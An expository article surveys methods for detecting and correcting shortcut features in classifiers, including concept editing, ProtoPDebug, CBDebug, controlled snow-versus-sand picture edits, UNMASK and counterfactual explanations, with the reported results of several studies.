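Suppose a sparrow model uses the surrounding grass to detect "striped chest", and this shortcut works for 90% of the test pictures. Someone who follows the model will do better than most people could alone, which will count as successful collaboration in the study. But that person will have accepted a model that may fail when the birds aren't near grass.

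In an exploratory analysis of the sparrow data, Bogani and colleagues looked at pictures that the model had labelled correctly. When people could not edit the concepts, they tended to reject the correct label more often as the number of wrong concepts increased. This tendency disappeared when people could edit the concepts. The two trends differed significantly, although neither was significant on its own.

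People who reject a correct label because the model's concepts are wrong lower joint accuracy, but, as in the bird study by Panousis and Marcos, it is sensible for them to distrust the model's reasons. Editing may have helped them by letting them correct the concepts and confirm that the label stayed the same. That would have given them a better reason to accept the label, but not to expect the model to detect the concepts correctly next time.

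### From corrections to retraining

Users have to repeat an intervention whenever the same mistake recurs. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) surveys methods that use people's feedback on explanations to change the model itself.

An early version comes from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. Someone marks the parts of the training data that should not matter, such as a tag in the corner of a picture. Training then penalises the model for being sensitive to them. For pictures, the penalty is the average over the training data of

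Σᵢ [(1 − *m*ᵢ) · *g*ᵢ]²

where *g*ᵢ is how fast the predicted probability changes with pixel *i*, and *m*ᵢ is 1 if the pixel is relevant and 0 if it is not. A pixel on the animal costs nothing. A pixel on the tag with a gradient of 3 adds 9 to the penalty.

*Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) turned this into a dialogue called explanatory interactive learning. The model selects an example, predicts its label and shows an explanation made with LIME. If the prediction is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, the user marks the irrelevant part. The software then adds copies of the example to the training data, with the same label but that part changed at random, so that it no longer predicts the label.

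They tested these copies on pictures of clothes with a small patch in one corner. The shade of the patch matched the label during training but was random in the test. Accuracy was 48% without corrections and 82% with one altered copy of each training picture. With more copies, accuracy exceeded the 85% reached with the gradient penalty. A program supplied the corrections, so the experiment shows what perfect feedback could do but doesn't test how well people would give it.

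Teso and Kersting also gave a questionnaire to 17 undergraduates from an introductory course on deep learning. It described a system learning to classify black-and-white pictures of nine pixels, and the students knew the correct rule, which was that both top corners had to be white. They saw the same predictions three times. The first time, without explanations, 35% believed that the system had learned the correct rule. The share rose to 65% when they saw explanations that came to highlight the two corners, then fell to 12% when they saw explanations that never did.

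Unlike joint accuracy, this question required the students to judge the model's reasons, and their answers changed with the explanations even though the predictions stayed the same. But the students knew exactly which two pixels to look for, and the questionnaire could not test whether they would notice an unfaithful explanation.

Marking pixels is slow because each picture needs its own mask. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) therefore lets users reject a whole concept. Its method, ProtoPDebug, works with prototype models such as ProtoPNet. The user looks at each prototype alongside the training pictures that match it best and can mark it to forget or to keep. Further training penalises prototypes that resemble the forbidden examples and rewards those that resemble the approved ones. The user then inspects the new prototypes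 and repeats the process until there is nothing left to reject.

In a test with five bird species, some prototypes showed branches or sky. After the user rejected the branches for one species, the model learned to use a chain instead, and the user had to reject that too. Two rounds of corrections were enough. The average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1, rose from 0.56 to 0.62. A COVID-19 classifier improved from 0.26 to 0.54 on chest X-rays from collections not used in training. Bontempelli and colleagues think marking bad prototypes is easy for "sufficiently expert and motivated" users, but many non-experts may not meet that condition for X-rays.

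### Why deleting a concept may not be enough

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) gives two reasons why deleting an unwanted concept may fail. The remaining concepts may carry some of the same information, so the model can still use the shortcut through them. Or the model may have relied on the deleted concept so heavily that it works badly without it.

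Their method, CBDebug, is for bottleneck models that learn or select concepts without concept labels for each picture. Some of these models display concepts as image patches, others as words. The process has five steps:

1. Users look through the concepts and mark those that should not matter, such as "beach" for a model that separates waterbirds from landbirds. The software removes them.
2. The software records how strongly each training picture activates the removed concepts. A judgement about a few concepts thus becomes information about thousands of pictures.
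3. It gives every training picture a weight, which is high if the picture goes against the shortcut.
4. It alters some of the low-weight pictures by adding an unwanted concept that may contradict the shortcut. For example, it may blend bamboo into a picture of a waterbird on water and keep the label "waterbird".
5. It retrains the model on the weighted and altered pictures.

To find the weights in step 3, the software makes a second copy of the data and shuffles the labels, which breaks any link between background and bird. It then trains a small classifier to estimate the probability η that a given combination of label and concept activations comes from the shuffled copy. The picture's weight is

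*u* = η / (1 − η)

A waterbird on land is rare in the original data but more common after shuffling. If η is 0.8, its weight is 4. A waterbird on water with an η of 0.4 has a weight of 0.67. For one user's choices, the average weights were:

| Training pictures | Number | Average weight | Number × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 0.6 | 634 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 7.1 | 398 |
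| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 1.1 | 3,848 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 2.9 | 534 |

Before weighting, 95% of the waterbirds were pictured on water. After weighting, these pictures have about 61% of the waterbirds' total weight. If the background were unrelated to the bird, they would have 26%, the share of all pictures that show water. The weights therefore make the shortcut much less useful but do not eliminate it, which is one reason to alter pictures as well.

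### Six students mark the concepts

In the user study, six computer science graduate students marked concepts for two tasks, telling waterbirds from landbirds and telling cats from dogs. In the second task, the shortcut was whether the animal was indoors or outdoors. For each task, the students marked concepts for both a model that used image patches and one that used words.

Enouen and Galhotra then retrained the models and measured accuracy on the group of pictures where each model did worst, such as waterbirds on land. A model that depends on the background usually does badly on such a group even if its overall accuracy is high.

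| Accuracy on the worst group | Patches, birds | Patches, cats and dogs | Words, birds | Words, cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Concepts deleted | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Concepts deleted, ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| ProtoPDebug | 71.6% | 52.4% | – | – |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

Deletion alone helped the patch models slightly but made the word models worse. Enouen and Galhotra suggest this is because the word models had only about 10 to 30 concepts, compared with 100 to 200 for the patch models, so deletion left them with fewer to use. Ordinary retraining brought shortcuts back. One original model used "bookcase" as a sign of a cat, and the retrained version used "bedroom". CBDebug gave the best result in every column of the results table, although results for the bird word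 models varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points.

The students agreed on 97.9% of the patch concepts for birds and 82.4% for cats and dogs, but on only 51.4% and 44.8% of the word concepts, respectively. Naming a concept evidently does not ensure that people agree on whether it is legitimate. Part of the gap may be due to the patch lists being longer, since two people who each mark only a few concepts in a long list will agree about most of the rest.

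The task was easier than an ordinary inspection because the researchers explained shortcuts to the students, using the example of wolves in snow, and asked them to find some. They had also added possible shortcuts to the word models' list of concepts. The study did not include a model free of shortcuts, so it does not show how often people would remove concepts that a model should keep. GPT-3.5, a language model, marked concepts about as usefully as the students did. Word models retrained with its choices scored 58.3% on the worst group of birds and 87.5% on the worst group of cats and dogs.

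Retraining can also leave a model relying on concepts that look strange. After CBDebug, the five most important concepts for "cat" in a word model still included "bird". In another model, which separated blonde from dark hair using GPT-3.5's choices, accuracy on the worst group rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, while average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. Its most important concepts for dark hair then included "dark color", but also "granite", "mirror" and "house".

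## Testing a suspected shortcut on the model itself

Retraining a model to ignore snow makes sense only if the model uses snow. A display of concepts may suggest that it does, but a user can also test this directly by changing the snow in many pictures and counting how often the prediction changes. This is like changing a concept's value in a bottleneck model, except that the user changes the picture itself, so the test covers every step from pixels to label.

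### Snow, sand and 200 huskies

Suppose a user suspects that a classifier treats snow as a sign of a wolf. The user collects 200 snow-free photographs of huskies, all of which the classifier labels "husky". An image editor replaces the ground in each one with snow and leaves the dog unchanged. The classifier now labels 150 of the 200 edited photographs "wolf".

The user can't yet conclude that the snow changed the predictions, because the edit also removed the grass or pavement, left traces of editing and perhaps blurred the outline of the paws. So the user goes back to the original photographs and uses the same program to replace the same area of ground with sand. This time only 10 pictures become "wolf", about 5%, compared with 75% for the snow edit. Side effects that the two edits share can therefore account for only about 5 of those 75 percentage points. The other 70 must come from something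 that differs between the snow and sand edits.

Other results would have led to other conclusions:

| "Wolf" after the snow edit | "Wolf" after the sand edit | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 150 of 200 | 10 of 200 | The classifier uses snow or something that comes with it. |
| 150 of 200 | 140 of 200 | It reacts to almost any change of ground, or to the editing. |
| 10 of 200 | 10 of 200 | Snow has no clear effect of its own in these pictures. |

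Without the control edit, the user could not tell the first row from the second. The 75% is the same kind of measure as the spurious score from the experiments with planted shortcuts.

Editing in a sand background does not rule out every other explanation, because snow is also whiter than sand. The classifier in the 2016 husky study responded to any light background at the bottom of the picture. A third edit, with a white concrete floor, would help show whether the classifier is responding to snow or to brightness. Thinking of such alternatives takes imagination and some knowledge of the subject, but no training in machine learning.

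### Edits that spoil the test

The snow edit might also whiten the dog's fur or tint the light blue. The sand edit would do neither, so the control would not reveal the problem. Somebody has to check the edited pictures for unintended changes like these.

An unrealistic edit can give misleading results. Delzer and Bender warn that neural networks behave unpredictably on pictures unlike their training data. A model might label a husky above a flat white rectangle a "wolf" for a reason that would never apply to a photograph. It might also keep the label "husky" when real snow would have changed it, so a flawed model would pass the test.

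Good edits are hard to make, even with recent software. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, built two collections of picture pairs in which the second picture should differ from the first in only one respect. They made the edits with Flux2, an image generator that follows written instructions:

- synCUB has 2,933 pairs of bird pictures. In each pair, one attribute of the bird changes, such as a plain breast that becomes spotted.
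- synCOCO has 2,534 pairs of everyday scenes. In each pair, one kind of object disappears, such as the umbrellas.

The researchers generated 9,000 candidates for synCOCO. A classifier checked whether the object was gone, then people reviewed the results. People rejected 903 (36%) of the 2,504 pairs that passed the automatic check, mostly because part of the object was still there. They also accepted 63% of the failed pairs they reviewed. Using the classifier alone would therefore have kept many bad edits and discarded many good ones. For synCUB, people reviewed only the pairs that the classifier had flagged, and the researchers estimate that up to about 10% of the others may be faulty.

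synCOCO contains only removals because added objects often looked wrong. A car, for example, rarely fits where a table used to be. A user who suspects that a model relies on cars may therefore do better to remove them from pictures than to add them.

### What a negative result rules out

If the snow edit changes none of the 200 predictions, a common rule of thumb gives 3/200 as the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval, so the edit would probably change fewer than 1.5% of similar pictures. This is good evidence that snow on the ground alone does not make this classifier label huskies as wolves. The test does not show whether falling snow, copyright tags or other unedited features affect its predictions.

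Counting labels can also miss an effect. If snow raises the "wolf" score from 4 to 9 while the "husky" score stays at 12, the label does not change, but snow might change the label of a blurred picture with a lower "husky" score. Recording the scores as well as the labels reveals the effect.

Removing a suspected shortcut may also leave the answer unchanged because other features can produce the same answer. For example, a classifier might answer "wolf" if it finds snow, or if it finds both yellow eyes and a long muzzle. Removing the snow from a picture of a typical wolf would not change the answer, because the eyes and muzzle are enough. The user would wrongly conclude that the classifier doesn't use snow, although adding snow to pictures of huskies would have shown that it does.

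Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, deal with such cases by testing sets of concepts. An abductive explanation is a set that is enough to keep the prediction when the software erases every other concept. A contrastive explanation is a set whose removal changes the prediction. Both must be minimal, which means that no smaller part of the set would do. For the imaginary classifier and a typical wolf in snow, they are:

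| Abductive (sufficient to keep "wolf") | Contrastive (removal changes "wolf") |
|---|---|
| Snow | Snow and yellow eyes |
| Yellow eyes and long muzzle | Snow and long muzzle |

Every contrastive set shares at least one concept with every abductive set, because an abductive set left unchanged would be enough to produce the same answer. One of the paper's search methods uses this relationship to find both kinds of set together.

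The software erases concepts inside the network rather than in the picture. It uses CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, to get a direction for each concept from written captions. It translates the classifier's activations into CLIP's, removes the concept's direction, translates the result back and lets the classifier finish its computation. With 200 concepts there are 2²⁰⁰ possible sets, so the software limits the search. It also assumes that if the classifier gives its original answer with some concepts erased, it will still give that answer when any of them are restored. This lets the software check each set with a single run.

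Canizales and colleagues examined five classifiers with vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts. Some pictures had thousands of explanations, but for most of the behaviours they studied, such as correctly recognising deer, ten or fewer explanations covered all the pictures. Sets of one or two concepts usually covered more pictures than larger sets. The concept "harbour" alone was sufficient for some pictures of ships, and "forest" alone was sufficient for some pictures of deer.

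These look like shortcuts that a user could test by editing pictures. Common explanations for satellite pictures of crops included "fairy" and "coal", which are harder to believe, so these directions may not represent what their names suggest. Erasing a concept inside the network avoids fake-looking pictures, but it may create activations that no real picture would produce, and nobody can check those by eye.

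### From a suspicious pattern to a tested one

All these tests need someone to name a feature first. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the whole process for text classifiers. Its main example is a task in which a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the second sentence contains a negation such as "never", so a classifier could use negation as a shortcut.

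UNMASK works in four steps:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns. It writes each one as a short piece of code that returns "true" or "false" for any text.
2. The software corrects the code, merges duplicates and keeps patterns that go with a particular label in two separate parts of the data. This reduced 625 candidates to 10.
3. The screening step looks at examples that contain the pattern but have a different correct label. It checks whether the classifier gives them the pattern's usual label more often than it does when the pattern is absent.
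4. In the counterfactual step, one language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing how the two sentences are related. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. The software then measures how far the probability of the pattern's usual label falls.

Ravuru and Srivastava tested two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, which they had trained for this task. All 10 patterns passed the screening for both, but the counterfactual step confirmed only nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Four of the 10 are:

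| Pattern | Usual label | Odds ratio in the data | Average fall in probability (percentage points) | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Implies | 3.49 | 15.0 | Both |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.86 | 7.9 | Both |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradicts | 5.39 | 6.8 | BERT only |
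| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.01 | 7.4 | Neither |

Ravuru and Srivastava point to the last row as evidence that a strong association in the data need not affect the model. But the average fall of 7.4 points is almost as large as the fall for negation. The pattern appears in only about 1% of contradictions, so it may have failed the test for lack of examples. The three patterns confirmed only for BERT are better evidence. For RoBERTa, removing them changed the probability by less than 3 points, which was not significantly different from zero.

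The software found no shortcuts in classifiers of film reviews. It tested patterns such as the presence of "stupid" or "crap", and none of the five in one dataset or the eight in another passed the counterfactual step. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because such words express the opinion that the classifier should detect. The classifiers may still use these words, however. The rewriting had to preserve the reviewer's opinion, so the language model probably replaced one harsh word with another.

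In a check of 100 rewritten texts, 94 kept their correct label. But Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the edits cannot hold everything else fixed. When several patterns occur in the same text, the software removes them together, so the fall in probability may exaggerate the effect of any one pattern. A text version of the sand edit would reword the same sentences to a similar extent but leave the pattern in place.

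Retraining provides some further evidence that the confirmed patterns matter. When Ravuru and Srivastava used them to correct BERT, its accuracy on HANS, a test in which word overlap is misleading, rose from about 52% to 65%.

### Changing a picture until the answer changes

For image classifiers, software can also start from the prediction and search for a feature that changes it. A visual counterfactual explanation is a version of a picture with a small, meaningful change that makes the classifier give a different answer. The user compares it with the original to see what changed.

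Delzer and Bender describe a classifier that distinguishes smiling from unsmiling faces. Every training photograph had a watermark, which was usually bolder on the smiling faces. One counterfactual turned an unsmiling face into a smiling one. Another left the mouth unchanged but made the watermark bolder, and the classifier still changed its answer to "smiling". Delzer and Bender call the first counterfactual true and the second false, because only the first face really belongs to the new category.

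A good counterfactual has to meet conflicting requirements. The change should be small but visible, the result should look like a real photograph, and only one feature should change at a time. Smooth Counterfactual Explorer, the method Delzer and Bender used, makes changes with a network trained to generate realistic pictures. When it produces several counterfactuals for one picture, it blocks the changes it has already made, so each new one has to alter something else. This can reveal a shortcut that the user had not thought of.

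Someone then has to judge which counterfactuals are false. If the classifier's answer flips in 100 pictures but the facial expression changes in only 70, the other 30 are false. A method called Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation adds the false ones to the training data with their original labels, so the classifier learns that an unsmiling face with a bold watermark is still unsmiling.

Delzer and Bender compared Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation with four other methods on nine biased datasets. They measured accuracy separately for each combination of category and shortcut, such as smiling faces with a faint watermark, and averaged the results. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation did best on six datasets and second best on two. In one version of the smile task, it raised the average from 59.4% to 86.6%. In one task with tissue samples from two hospitals, where the shortcut was the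 colour of the stain, the average stayed at 75.4%.

### Testing the concepts in a display

Edited pictures can also show whether a concept deserves its name. Klotz and colleagues used their pairs to test sparse autoencoders trained on the activations of two large vision networks. They matched each human label, such as "spotted breast", with up to three autoencoder features that tended to be active in the pictures with that label. If an edit turns a plain breast into a spotted one, the features for "spotted" should switch on and the features for "plain" should switch off. The alignment score is

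score = Δ(added) − Δ(removed)

Each Δ is the average change in whether any of the attribute's features is active, counting active as 1 and inactive as 0. Suppose that in 100 pairs, the features for the added attribute switch on in 60 and off in 5, so Δ(added) is 0.55. The features for the removed attribute switch off in 45 and on in 5, so Δ(removed) is −0.40. The score is 0.95 out of a possible 2. For synCOCO, where nothing is added, the maximum is 1.

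Untrained autoencoders and random activations scored close to zero, so this score passes a check that several older measures failed. Autoencoders with more features often matched the human labels better but had lower alignment scores. A match can also mislead. For example, the four pictures that most activated a feature matched to "sports ball" all showed tennis, but one had no visible ball. A user would probably accept the label, but removing the ball from a tennis picture would test it.

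The researchers also checked features for attributes that nobody had edited. These features still switched on or off in 21% of cases in synCUB and 12% in synCOCO, either because they respond to more than one thing or because the edits changed more than they should. Even a correctly named feature may have no influence on a classifier's answer. Testing for that influence would require running both pictures of each pair through the classifier and comparing the predictions.

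*ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) tests concepts such as blood vessels and lesions in photographs of the retina. It works much like LIME, but explains a concept instead of a diagnosis. The software alters different regions of the picture, and a second model learns to predict how strongly each concept still registers.

One study compared concepts from MedSAM, a network that outlines structures in medical images, with concepts from a model that combines vision and language. A separate model that imitated the concepts' responses did best with MedSAM, accounting for about 85% of the variation (*R*² = 0.8503). MedSAM's concepts were also better located in the image, while the vision-language concepts were more faithful for blood vessels and more stable under some kinds of image fault. The 85% figure measures how closely the separate model imitates the responses, and does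 not show that a diagnosis depends on the blood vessels or that the network has identified them correctly.

### What a non-expert can do

A shortcut test combines tasks that need very different skills:

| Task | Who can do it |
|---|---|
| Suggest a feature to test | A non-expert, or a language model that proposes many |
| Suggest a control edit | A non-expert, with help in thinking of side effects |
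| Edit hundreds of pictures | Software |
| Judge whether the edits look right | A non-expert for dogs, a specialist for X-rays |
| Run the model and count changes | Software |
| Decide how far the result applies | Someone who understands sampling and the model's intended use |
| Judge whether the feature is a good reason | Someone who knows the subject |

Software can measure how much a pattern affects a classifier, but deciding whether the pattern is a good reason for a prediction requires a judgement about the task. UNMASK also examined classifiers of toxic online comments and confirmed 10 "spurious" patterns. Removing the names of ethnic and religious groups lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 52 percentage points. That is a serious fault, because people can mention Muslims without insulting anyone. But the largest fall, 67 points, came from removing insults such as "idiot", and most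 people would consider an insult a good reason to call a comment toxic.

Google's What-If Tool, released in 2018, lets people change the values in a record and see the new prediction without programming. It works better for tables of ages and incomes than for photographs, where it is hard to change one thing realistically. Users still have to choose the feature to test, a control and enough examples.

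The recent studies offer little evidence about how well non-experts would do these jobs. Four of the researchers reviewed the edited pictures for synCUB and synCOCO. Canizales and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to decide which concepts were relevant. Delzer and Bender replaced the human judge of counterfactuals with a classifier that had learned the right answer for each task from unbiased data. A real user might miss a change in a watermark or disagree about whether a face is smiling.

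People may also fail to run an available test. In the study of emails and sparrows by Bogani and colleagues, about a third of the participants who could change a concept with one click never did. Running a controlled test on hundreds of pictures takes much more work.
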